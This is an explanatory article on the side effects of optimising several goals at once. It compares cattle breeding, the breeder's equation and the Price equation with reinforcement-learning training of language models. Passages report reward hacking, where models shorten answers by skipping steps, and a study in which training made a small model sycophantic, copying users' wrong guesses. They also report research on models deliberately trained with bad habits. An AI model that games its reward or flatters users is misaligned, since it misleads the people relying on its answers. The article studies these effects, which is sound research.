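# Side effects of optimising for several goals at once

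## What does it mean to pursue several goals at once, and what is a side effect?

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for options that do well on several measures at once. Investors use it to balance return against risk, engineers to design cars that are both quick and economical, and delivery companies to match couriers with orders. The measures usually conflict, so no option is best on all of them, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A search that improves the chosen measures can also change other outcomes, and these changes are its side effects.

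A breeder ranks her cows on milk yield and growth and breeds the next generation from the top of the list. She keeps no record of fertility. Her breeding programme is an *optimiser*, meaning any process that searches for or selects what scores highest. A *goal* is an outcome that the people running the optimiser want. Hers are cows that give plenty of milk over their lives and calves that grow fast. She can't observe a young cow's lifetime yield, so she ranks on the first year's milk. That figure is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. A *trait* is any measurable property, whether or not anyone targets it, so fertility is a trait even though it doesn't affect her ranking.

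Now suppose a developer wants a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to give sound answers to maths questions and to keep them quick to read. The optimiser here is the training algorithm. It receives only two measurements of each answer, which are whether it matches an answer key and how many tokens (word fragments) it contains. The developer doesn't score the model's many other traits, such as its politeness or its readiness to admit doubt.

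Developers often do this kind of training by reinforcement learning. A model's *policy* is its rule for how likely it is to produce each possible output. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one method, in which the model produces several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Answers above that average become more probable, and answers below it become less probable. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. A correct answer gets 1 minus a penalty, which grows as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same question. In a made-up example with two correct answers, two wrong ones and the penalty at half strength, the shorter correct answer gets about 0.87 and the longer one about 0.63.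 Compared with the average of the other three, the shorter answer is 0.65 higher, the longer one is 0.35 higher, and each wrong answer is 0.5 lower. Training therefore favours both correct answers, the shorter one more strongly. Politeness isn't part of the reward, but it can still change because each adjustment alters the network that produces all of the model's answers.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

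A *trade-off* exists when the only way to do better on one goal is to do worse on another. The table shows five cows with invented scores out of ten. The last three columns give their totals under different weights, with the winner in bold.

| Cow | Milk | Growth | Equal weights | Milk 80%, growth 20% | Milk 30%, growth 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | **7.6** | 4.1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | **6.5** | 7.4 | 5.9 |
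| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | **7.2** |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

We can rule out cow E before discussing priorities, because she gives half as much milk as B and grows no faster. Under the standard definition, given in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018), one option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B and C both dominate E. No cow dominates A, B, C or D, so these four make up the *Pareto front* (named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto), the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

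A breeder who owns only cow E faces no trade-off yet, because swapping E for C improves both milk and growth. The two goals conflict only at the front. So when someone defends a bad result on one goal as necessary for another, it's worth asking whether they had reached the front.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reports a measured example from language-model training. Its method puts less weight on brevity as the model's answers approach the maximum brevity reward, and one setting controls how strongly it does this. When the experimenters increased that setting, average correctness on a set of training problems rose and the average brevity reward fell, based on results averaged over three training runs. This is good evidence of a trade-off with this method, but it doesn't rule out another method that does better on both.

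### Weights, limits and priorities

The most common way to handle several goals is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results. Breeders call theirs a selection index. In the table, the breeder's choice of weights determines which cow is selected. Equal weights select cow B, giving milk more than 75% of the weight selects cow A, and giving it less than about 44% selects cow D.

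Real systems behave the same way. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) used snapshots from the dispatch system of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, including one with 349 orders and 284 couriers. With equal weights on three measures, the software found a plan with 340 minutes of pickup duration and 166 minutes of delivery delay. When pickup duration had ten times the weight of the other two measures, it fell to 286 minutes, but delivery delay rose to 368 minutes.

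When goals are combined in a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between them, and not always one that people would recognise as their own. *OrderGrad* (2026), which calls the weighted sum of correctness and length a common approach in language-model training, compares its own method with a baseline that awards 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.2 times the answer's length as a share of 3,072 tokens. Under this baseline, cutting 1,536 tokens from the average answer is worth exactly as much as getting another 10% of the questions right. It's hard to say whether anyone would agree to that rate if it were put to them in those terms. In the experiment, the baseline's outputs collapsed and it performed poorly. *OrderGrad* attributes this to the length penalty, though a weak baseline also makes the paper's own method look better.

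The units of each measure also affect a weighted sum. InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve Enters Google Cloud as an Agentic System for Algorithm Optimization* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a coding agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that discovers and improves algorithms. It proposes candidate programs, the customer's own software scores them, and the scores guide the next round. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* gives a stock-keeping example of a weighted sum, in which the score is one weight times the share of goods in stock, minus another weight times the inventory held. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises bringing measures to comparable ranges first, because a measure with no upper bound will otherwise dominate one that runs from 0 to 1.

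If every weight is positive, a dominated option can never win a weighted sum, because the option that dominates it has a higher total. But some undominated options don't win under any weights. Cow C beats B only if growth weighs more than three times as much as milk, and beats D only if milk weighs more than one and a half times as much as growth. No weights satisfy both conditions, so C never wins, even though she is on the front. Emmerich and Deutz point out that where the front bends inward, weighted sums tend to return only the extremes. A breeder who wants an animal that is moderately good at both may therefore get only specialists, however she adjusts the weights.

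She could get C by setting a *limit*, which means optimising one goal while holding another at an acceptable level. Among cows that score at least 6 for growth, C has the best milk yield. If she lowers the limit to 5 she gets B, and if she raises it to 7 she gets D. Google Cloud offers this as the alternative for the stock-keeping problem: maximising the share of goods in stock, and giving a heavily negative score to any program whose inventory exceeds the budget. Repeating the search with different budgets traces the Pareto front. Emmerich and Deutz observe that it is difficult to choose a sensible range of limits before anyone knows where the front lies.

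*When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on models that reason about video, includes a training run that works this way. The experimenters set a target of 2,500 tokens for the average answer. After each training step, the algorithm compares the actual average with the target and changes the weight on length by 0.01 times the relative overshoot. If answers average 3,000 tokens, which is 20% over the target, the weight goes up by 0.002. If they average less than the target, the weight goes down, to a minimum of zero. Setting a limit therefore lets the developer choose the length and leaves the algorithm to find a matching weight, whereas with a weighted sum she has to choose the weight and see what length results.

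Some requirements work better as limits than as weighted goals. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate for correctness, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast or cheap it is.

The remaining method is a *strict order of priority*, also called lexicographic optimisation because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The optimiser does as well as possible on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. The breeder gets A if she puts milk first and D if she puts growth first. The second goal has no effect in either case, because no other cow ties with A on milk or with D on growth.

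Giving one goal absolute priority can make the others much worse. In Ceyhan's larger snapshot, with 449 orders, equal weights gave a plan with 4 minutes of pickup delay, 368 minutes of delivery delay and 476 minutes of pickup duration. Absolute priority for pickup delay removed the 4 minutes but raised delivery delay to 2,034 minutes and pickup duration to 853. The increases that strict priority requires may be somewhat smaller, because the software evidently doesn't always find the best plan available. Another strict-priority run in the same session returned a dominated plan, which an exact search would never do.

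An easier way to approximate strict priority is to add the second goal as a term too small to overturn the first. For a program that plays matches, Google Cloud suggests adding the number of matches won to the share of possible points scored, with that share multiplied by a fraction below 1. An extra win then always outranks any number of points. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) applies much the same idea to language models. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The answer's length, as a share of the maximum, is then added if longer reasoning tends to get that question right, or subtracted if shorter reasoning does, so a correct answer can never score below a wrong one.

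The formula always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, but training raises the *average* reward, which is an ordinary weighted sum of accuracy and length. A policy can therefore make up for lower accuracy with shorter answers. Suppose, on questions where length is penalised, that one policy is right 80% of the time and uses 90% of the permitted length. Its average reward is −0.1. A policy that is right only 60% of the time but uses 20% of the length averages 0.4, so training would favour it. These numbers are invented, and the paper's design reduces the risk by penalising length only where shorter reasoning was more accurate.

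### Trade-offs, side effects and failing proxies

Weights, limits and priorities all act on measures included in the score. The breeder's score doesn't include fertility. Suppose she stops breeding from cows like C and starts breeding from cows like B, which conceive less easily and pass this on to their daughters. She will record a large gain in milk and a small loss of growth. The loss of growth is part of a trade-off between goals she chose, and she can change the weights if she dislikes it. The fall in fertility is a *side effect*, which is a change in an untargeted outcome caused by optimising the targeted ones. (Breeders call a change that selection on one trait causes in another a correlated response.) Side effects needn't be harmful. If cows like B were more fertile than cows like C, the rise in fertility would also be a side effect.

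A different problem arises if first-year milk goes up and lifetime milk doesn't, perhaps because the cows that start strongest also wear out soonest. Lifetime milk was one of her goals all along, but her proxy has stopped tracking it, even though the records look excellent. The developer can run into the same problem when the model cuts its token count by leaving out steps and abbreviating heavily, so that a shorter answer takes longer to read. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that lowers what the reward was meant to measure. More generally, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

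One round of selection can produce side effects, trade-offs and failing proxies together, and a breeder may not know at first which she is looking at. If the outcome that got worse was never a goal, the decline is a side effect. If it was a goal, she can check the measure that stands for it. In a trade-off the measure falls along with the goal, whereas a failing proxy holds steady or rises. The answer depends partly on which outcomes people have chosen as goals. Once the breeder starts to record fertility and gives it a weight, the same decline becomes a trade-off, and she has to decide how much milk she would give up to stop it.

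## Why does selecting for some traits change others?

The breeder's switch from cows like C to cows like B lowers the herd's fertility only if the daughters take after their mothers. The side effect therefore depends on how much of a chosen cow's advantage her calves inherit, and which other traits they inherit with it.

### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Suppose the herd averages 8,000 kg of milk in the first year, and the breeder breeds only from animals that average 9,000 kg. (Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their female relatives.) This 1,000 kg gap is the *selection differential*. The next generation won't average 9,000 kg, because some of the chosen cows owed their yield to good feed or an easy winter, which calves don't inherit.

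*Heritability* is the additive genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The additive part comes from genes whose effects simply sum, which makes it the part that parents pass on dependably. If first-year milk has a heritability of 0.3, the daughters will average about 8,300 kg. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, writes this *breeder's equation* as

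R = h²S

where R is the response, h² the heritability and S the selection differential. Heritability belongs to a herd as much as to a trait. On a farm that gives every cow the same ration, less of the variation in milk comes from feeding, so the heritability of milk is higher there.

### Why traits change together

Two traits have a *genetic correlation* when their inherited parts vary together in a population. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. If it is negative for milk and fertility, cows with better genes for milk tend to have worse genes for fertility, so a breeder who selects for milk gets less fertile cows.

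One cause is *pleiotropy*, in which a single gene affects several traits. A gene variant might lead a cow to put more energy into milk and leave her with smaller reserves for conceiving. Some genes affect both brain size and body size, and when experimenters selected animals for one, the other changed as well.

The other cause is *linkage*. Genes sit in a row along chromosomes, and a parent passes on long stretches of chromosome at a time. If a variant that raises milk yield is close to an unrelated variant that lowers fertility, a breeder who selects one gets both. This association weakens over generations because chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, a process called recombination. If swaps separate the two variants in 1% of eggs and sperm, then with random mating the association loses 1% of its strength each generation, and about 90% of it remains after ten. For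 genes on different chromosomes, the association halves each generation, so almost nothing remains after ten. Recombination can't undo pleiotropy, because only one gene is involved.

A breeder's records don't directly show the genetic correlation between two traits. Cows on good pasture may give more milk and also conceive more easily, so the two traits can be positively correlated in the herd even if the genes that raise milk yield tend to lower fertility. The breeder would see that her best milkers were also her most fertile cows, select the best milkers, and get less fertile daughters.

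### Many traits at once

For several traits the breeder's equation becomes

Δz = Gb

where Δz lists the changes in the trait averages. The list b (β in most papers) holds the pressure on each trait, which is how much an animal's relative breeding success rises with one more unit of that trait while the other traits stay the same. G is a table with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits in the other cells. A covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other, and dividing it by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation.

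The change in one trait equals the sum, across its row of G, of each cell times the pressure on the matching trait. A trait under no pressure will still change if it covaries with traits that are under pressure, unless their effects cancel.

Russell Lande used this form in 1979 to study the evolution of brain and body size. At the time, field biologists typically estimated selection one trait at a time, according to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023). *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) gave them a way to estimate b by regressing survival or breeding success on all the measured traits together.

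One of their data sets shows why that can mislead. Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) reproduces the figures. The survivors' thoraxes were smaller than those of the whole sample by 0.06 standard deviations, so a biologist who measured only thoraxes might conclude that a small thorax was a mild advantage. But the regression gives a direct pressure of +0.58 on thorax size, meaning that among bugs alike in head, wings and back plate, those with a larger thorax survived more often. The direct pressure on wing length was −0.74, and wing length and thorax size had a correlation of 0.71. Pressure on the wings therefore contributed −0.74 × 0.71, or about −0.53, to the change in thorax size, and the other two traits contributed another −0.12. The total is −0.07, which matches the recorded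 −0.06 apart from rounding. The small drop in thorax size could be chance in a sample of 94, but the two direct pressures are three and four times their standard errors.

The storm only removed bugs from the population, and whether the next generation differs depends on G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits. This is why Svensson considers the separation of selection from inheritance the 1983 paper's lasting legacy.

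Arnold later estimated G for garter snakes in California. Inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. The genetic variances were 35.5 for the body count and 37.3 for the tail count, with a covariance of 11.4. From G and the differences between the populations, he calculated a total selection pressure of 0.414 on the body count and 0.134 on the tail count. Holsinger calculated that selection on the body count accounts for 49% of the difference in tail count. That figure holds only if G stayed constant and selection, rather than random drift between isolated populations, produced the differences.

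### A herd with three traits

The following numbers are made up. Yield, growth and fertility each have a variance of 1 and are fully heritable, so offspring inherit a parent's whole advantage.

| G | Yield | Growth | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Growth | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Fertility | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1 |

To compare breeding programmes fairly, the breeder should put the same effort into each. She always picks parents that average one standard deviation above the herd on her selection index. If b holds the weights of the index, its standard deviation is the square root of b′Gb (each weight times the matching entry of Gb, added up), and the response is

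Δz = Gb / √(b′Gb)

With equal weights on yield and growth, yield changes by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, growth by the same amount, and fertility by −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. b′Gb is 1.3 + 1.3 = 2.6, and dividing these changes by its square root, 1.61, gives the second row below.

| Selection | Yield | Growth | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| For yield | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| For yield and growth | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.43 |
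| For yield, against growth | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.08 |

When the breeder selects for yield alone, growth rises by 0.30 although she has given it no weight, and fertility falls by 0.40. Adding growth as a goal makes the fall in fertility slightly worse, because both goals pull fertility down. It isn't much worse, since the same effort now has to serve two goals. A dairy farmer who wants small cows that eat less might select for yield and against growth. The pull on fertility from yield is then −0.4 and the pull from growth is +0.3, so they nearly cancel, and after scaling fertility falls by only 0.08. Fertility has a weight of zero in all three programmes. What happens to it depends on the mix of targets, and a breeder can't work that out by looking at each target separately. (She could also add weight on fertility to hold it constant, at some cost to her other goals.)

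The formula Gb can predict a fall in fertility only if G has a row for fertility. If nobody has measured fertility, it will still fall, but the prediction won't include the change. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare Gb with a more direct calculation, the genetic covariance between one trait and breeding success. This calculation doesn't require a list of the other traits that matter, but a breeder can't use it to tell whether selection acted on fertility itself or on something correlated with it.

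### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a general version of the covariance calculation in 1970. It applies to any population whose members change in frequency, not only to animals.

Give each member a trait score s and a growth factor ω, which is its share of the population after one round divided by its share before. Shares always sum to 1, so the average of ω, weighted by the old shares, is 1. If the scores stay the same, the new average score is E(ωs), where E means the average over the old population. The change in the average is

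ΔT = E(ωs) − E(s) = E(ωs) − E(ω)E(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The middle step only multiplies E(s) by 1. If each member's score also changes, by Δs, one more term appears:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The covariance is the *selection* term, and the other term is the *transmission* term. In the milk example, the selection term is the selection differential, 1,000 kg. The daughters gained only 300 kg, so the transmission term is −700 kg, the part of the advantage that came from feed, weather and luck. Rogers shows that S in the breeder's equation equals this covariance, so the equation can also be written as R = h²Cov(ω, s).

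*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation as a common form for natural selection and learning algorithms. A made-up example shows how it applies to a language model whose answers are correct and polite 30% of the time, correct and blunt 20%, wrong and polite 20%, and wrong and blunt 30%. Training rewards only correctness, and one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of polite answers rises from 50% to 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 52%. If such updates continued until the model gave only correct answers, the share would rise to 60%, which was the original share of polite answers among the correct ones.

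### Trait hitchhiking in language models

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning. Their population consists of prompt–answer pairs, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. They call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't target it but the redistribution of probability still raises or lowers it.

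The first simulation replaces the neural network with a table of probabilities for 512 prompts, with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which sets its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also carry a trait that never affects the reward. The experimenters made this trait more common among the good answers in some runs and among the bad answers in others. Over 2,000 updates, the trait's overall frequency rose in the runs that tied it to good answers and fell in those that tied it to bad ones.

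The running total of the covariances followed the trait's path almost perfectly, but it had to, because the equation is exact when every probability is known. The more useful result seems to be that the reward followed the same course whether the trait was rising or falling, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't have told which was happening.

#### The hint experiment

The same paper then reports an experiment on a real but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. The experimenters gave it arithmetic questions with four options, along with a user's guess at the answer. The guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group saw no guesses. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whatever the user had guessed. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per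 update and eight answers to each question.

To measure sycophancy, the experimenters asked each model 512 other questions twice, with the user suggesting a different wrong answer each time. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. A model that ignores the user's suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained on prompts where the user's guess was right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong guess in the test. In the control runs, and in the runs where the guess was right 10% or 25% of the time, the guess had almost no effect by the end of training. In every condition, the summed covariances were within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over three runs.

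The dividing line makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a user who is right half the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the sum. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left it little room for working. Unlike the simulated trait, copying therefore earned reward during training, which made it closer to a shortcut than to a trait that changes only because it is linked to a rewarded one. Still, training produced models that gave wrong answers on request, even though wrong answers never earned reward.

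#### Tracking features inside a model

Traits can also be internal to a model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some inputs. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features on the thirteenth of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B-Base while training that model on school-level word problems. They followed the five features that had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers before training, the five that had the strongest negative ones, and five that had almost none. They trained only the layers above the thirteenth, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero.

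Over 20 updates, features that correlated positively with correctness generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the share of correct answers kept rising, from 16% early in training to 63% near the end. For the ten features that started out correlated with correctness, the change that the Price equation gave for each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the change the experimenters measured on fresh samples, across three runs.

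Because the equation is an identity, that high correlation mainly confirms that about 500 sampled answers are enough to estimate its terms. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because the experimenters measured each feature's correlation with correctness before training, and these correlations generally predicted which way the features would change.

The experimenters repeated the runs with every layer open to training, which let the score of a fixed text change. The transmission term, which measures that change, averaged 55% of the size of the observed change for the five features with positive correlations and 2% for the five with negative ones. One feature fell by about 0.05 during the first three updates. Selection had raised it by roughly 0.10, because training favoured texts that carried it, but the network also began to register it more weakly in the same texts, which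 lowered it by about 0.15. A developer who saw only the net fall would have wrongly concluded that selection had lowered the feature. The first estimates rested on very uneven samples, so the experimenters checked them with fresh answers, and the two effects had opposite signs in all three runs.

#### Accounting and forecasting

Soubki and colleagues say that the Price equation accounts for changes between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) but does not forecast them. Calculating ω requires the updated model, and by then a developer can measure the trait directly. A forecast would need a further assumption about how the covariances change during training. The equation helps split a change that has already happened into parts, and a developer can repeat the calculation throughout training instead of testing only the finished model.

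*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes a method for forecasting the effects of replacing one reward model with another. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a model that predicts human judgements. To measure how much a feature of an answer, such as its formatting, adds to the score, the method deletes the feature, leaves every other character unchanged and records the average drop in score. It then multiplies the changes in these average drops, from the old reward model to the new one, by the covariances of the features among the current policy's answers to the same prompt. This has the same form as Gb, with the feature covariances as G and the changes in average drop as b.

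The forecast shares Gb's weaknesses. Length may matter even if only the reward for formatting has changed, because answers with more formatting are often longer and the new reward model may favour them for their length. Rewards may also not be additive, since one more formatted element adds less in an answer that already has a dozen. The size of the change, as opposed to its pattern, depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

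### Where breeding and training differ

Breeders can estimate G before selecting by comparing relatives. Lande and Price (1989), in *Genetic Correlations and Maternal Effect Coefficients Obtained from Offspring-Parent Regression*, warn that the standard formulas give wrong estimates when selection has already acted on the parents or when mothers influence their young other than through genes, and they give a correction. The work is slow, and Arnold's two-trait table for garter snakes took about 1,000 young from 100 mothers. Breeders who have such a table can use it to plan, at least until selection changes G.

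A developer can sample thousands of answers in an afternoon and calculate the covariances between any traits she can score, which gives her an advantage over the breeder. But each update changes the distribution of answers, so those covariances may not hold after a few hundred updates.

Recombination gives breeders a second advantage. It keeps producing new combinations of genes, so a patient breeder may find an animal that has the high-yield variant without the low-fertility variant next to it. Training has no comparable step that recombines the traits of two good answers. A model's answers do vary, and some will combine traits in unusual ways, but a trait that accompanies every correct answer will become more common as correct answers do.

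The largest difference between breeding and training a neural network is that an update that makes one of the network's answers more likely also shifts its answers to other prompts. The same parameters produce every answer, so the update affects even prompts that never came up in training. Choosing one cow for breeding doesn't alter the genes of a cow in the next field, and in the table simulation an update on one prompt left the probabilities for all other prompts unchanged. The Price equation counts the network's shifts as selection, because ω measures only how much more likely an answer became. A positive covariance between ω and a trait therefore doesn't prove that rewarded answers had more of the trait.

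#### The argument over the analogy

People who write about AI risk disagree about how far the breeding comparison goes and whether it is reassuring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares training to natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced a species that uses contraception. Critics in online forums reply that breeding is the closer comparison, because developers choose the training data and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals mate and the conditions they live in. People bred dogs to get along with humans, and most dogs do. Some of these critics think training should work better than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter on every example instead of relying on chance mutations, and because a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent a complicated idea of what its developers want.

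Defenders of the book's conclusion answer that selection controls only the traits somebody applies pressure to. Tigers are bright orange, a colour humans notice at once, because their prey can't tell orange from green, so there was no selection against it. Dog breeders started with an animal whose traits and range of variation they knew, and they still got pugs that struggle to breathe. A network can vary in many more ways, most of which its developers don't know.

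One reply is that a network's behaviour doesn't vary arbitrarily where nobody tests it. Training seems to favour simple functions, and developers can supply billions of examples to specify the one they want. This helps only if the simplest function that fits the examples is also the one the developers want, and the two sides disagree about how likely that is.

In the three-trait herd example, they would be arguing about the rows of G that nobody has filled in. The pugs are strong evidence that unmonitored traits can go badly wrong even when breeders know the animal well. Breeders did select for friendliness in dogs, so it gives little evidence about the traits they ignored. Neither example establishes how a language model's untargeted traits covary with the rewarded ones. Researchers have to measure that for each model.

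#### A case that selection mostly doesn't explain

Even when a training method clearly involves selection, the selection may not be what changes the model. *Consistency training* teaches a model to agree with itself across repeated attempts or different phrasings, usually without human-written answers. In several versions, the model writes candidate answers, a scoring rule picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to have bad habits, such as reward hacking or agreeing with users' mistakes.

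They first proved that picking the top scorer increases bad behaviour if that behaviour becomes more common as the score rises, reduces it if it becomes less common, and should not change it if the two are unrelated. In the first case, the effect grows with the number of candidates.

For most combinations of method and habit, the score was nearly unrelated to bad behaviour, which varied by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Yet the habits still changed a good deal. In one set of runs on reward hacking, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. With one candidate there is nothing to select, but two of the methods still cut reward hacking by 22 and 17 percentage points, among the best results for any number of candidates. Africa and Mani favour the explanation that the answers used for retraining differed as a group from the model's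 normal output, so training on any of them changed the model. They call this distributional shift and leave the full causal account open.

The result doesn't contradict the Price equation, because the two papers use the word *selection* differently. Africa and Mani use it to mean picking among candidates by score. In the Price equation, it covers any change in the probabilities of answers. A Price calculation on these models would therefore count the drop in reward hacking as selection, although the scoring rule contributed very little to it.

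Sycophancy is a partial exception. Retraining on one unscored answer per question lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points, while picking the answer in which the model had most confidence raised it by 4.2 points, and asking the model to improve its own draft raised it by 7.8. This suggests that picking or revising answers did matter here. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because only one method, which kept answers that agreed across different formats, had a statistically significant difference from unscored retraining.

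## What changes when two goals support or oppose each other?

In the made-up herd with three traits, the breeder raised yield by 1.00 when she selected for yield alone and by 0.81 when she also selected for growth. Her chosen parents stood out from the herd by the same amount both times, so the reduction of 0.19 came from adding the second goal. The size of that reduction depends on how closely the two goals are linked.

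### The cost of dividing effort

Suppose two traits have equal weights, a variance of 1, full heritability and a correlation of r. Each entry of Gb is then 1 + r, and b′Gb is 2(1 + r), so each trait improves by

(1 + r) / √(2(1 + r)) = √((1 + r) / 2)

standard deviations per generation. If the breeder selects for one trait alone, that trait improves by 1 and the other changes by r.

| Correlation | Selecting for both: gain in each | Selecting for one: gain in that trait | Selecting for one: change in the other |
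|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| −0.9 | 0.22 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

Pursuing two goals at once slows progress on each, even when the goals support each other. When a breeder selects cows for two traits with a correlation of 0.5, each trait improves 13% more slowly than it would if selected for alone. The slowdown disappears only at a correlation of 1, when the two traits are effectively one. Unrelated traits each improve 29% more slowly, because very few cows are outstanding at both and the breeder has to accept parents that are a little less impressive on each. Cows that are outstanding at both are even rarer when the traits oppose each other.

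When a breeder selects for n unrelated traits at once, each improves 1/√n times as much as it would if selected alone. With four traits, each improves half as much, and with 25, a fifth as much. Total progress still increases, since four traits improving at half speed add up to twice the gain from one, but a breeder who cares mainly about milk will see it improve more slowly.

### Taking turns, thresholds and indexes

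A breeder might hope to avoid the drawbacks of selecting for several traits at once by working on one trait for a few generations and then moving to the next, a method called *tandem selection*. In 1942, Hazel and Lush compared this method with a selection index and with *independent culling levels*, which require an animal to pass a separate threshold for each trait. They found that for unrelated traits of equal value, variance and heritability, the index made the most progress and tandem selection the least. Young (1961) extended the comparison to correlated traits in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*.

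For two unrelated traits of equal importance, index selection gains 41% more per generation than tandem selection. The advantage falls to 15% at a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 100% at −0.5. In the table above, a breeder who selects for one trait at −0.5 gains 1 on it and loses 0.5 on the other, for a total of 0.5. If she selects for both, she gains 0.5 on each, for a total of 1. Opposed goals slow both methods, but they slow tandem selection more, because selecting for one trait undoes part of the previous gain on the other.

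(The correlation in Young's comparison is the one between the animals' measured traits. If the two traits are equally important and equally heritable, the genetic correlation changes the gains from both methods in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is better.)

Selection by thresholds falls in between. To keep 10% of a herd based on two unrelated and equally important traits, a breeder would keep the animals in the top 32% on both traits, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. Selection by an index gains 10% more than this, because a cow with a record milk yield and growth just below the threshold is rejected under thresholds but can still rank near the top of an index. When the traits have a correlation of −0.5, the index gains 22% more than thresholds.

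All these advantages shrink when one goal matters much more than the other. If one of two unrelated traits is three times as important as the other, the index beats selection on that trait alone by 5%. Hazel (1943), who built three indexes from the records of an Iowa pig herd, adds that the index is superior only if each trait has its proper weight. Young notes that the method with the largest gain isn't always the cheapest. For example, a breeder who uses thresholds can sell slow-growing calves before paying to raise them to milking age.

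### Two pairs of eyespots

Experiments on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* suggest that a correlation can leave out something important about how two traits are linked, although the formulas above treat it as a full description.

The butterfly's wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) compared selection on the size of two forewing spots with selection on the colour of two hindwing spots, meaning how much of each spot is black. They bred some lines for the same change in both spots, such as both larger or both blacker, and others for opposite changes, such as one larger and the other smaller. They selected roughly 40 females per line in each of ten generations, and ran two copies of every line.

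The table gives the ranges across all lines and both spots. The response is the change in a spot per unit of selection differential.

| | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation between the two spots | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Response, same direction | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Response, opposite directions | 0.20 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

The experimenters could change the sizes of the two spots in opposite directions about as easily as in the same direction. Within ten generations, the lines included combinations of large and small spots that didn't exist in the starting population. Colour also changed quickly, by two to three standard deviations, when the experimenters pushed both spots the same way, but it barely changed when they pushed the spots in opposite directions.

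The correlations alone do not explain such a large difference. If two spots vary equally and have correlation r, the share of their genetic variation that sets them apart is (1 − r)/2, or 21% for size and 16% for colour. The spots should therefore still have separated in colour, though more slowly than in size.

Allen and colleagues favour an explanation based on how the wing develops. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that weakens as it spreads. The strength of the signal sets the size of the spot, and each spot has its own source. Colour depends on the signal level at which the surrounding tissue switches from making gold scales to black ones. That level seems to be the same across a large part of the wing, so a gene that changes it for one spot changes it for the neighbours too.

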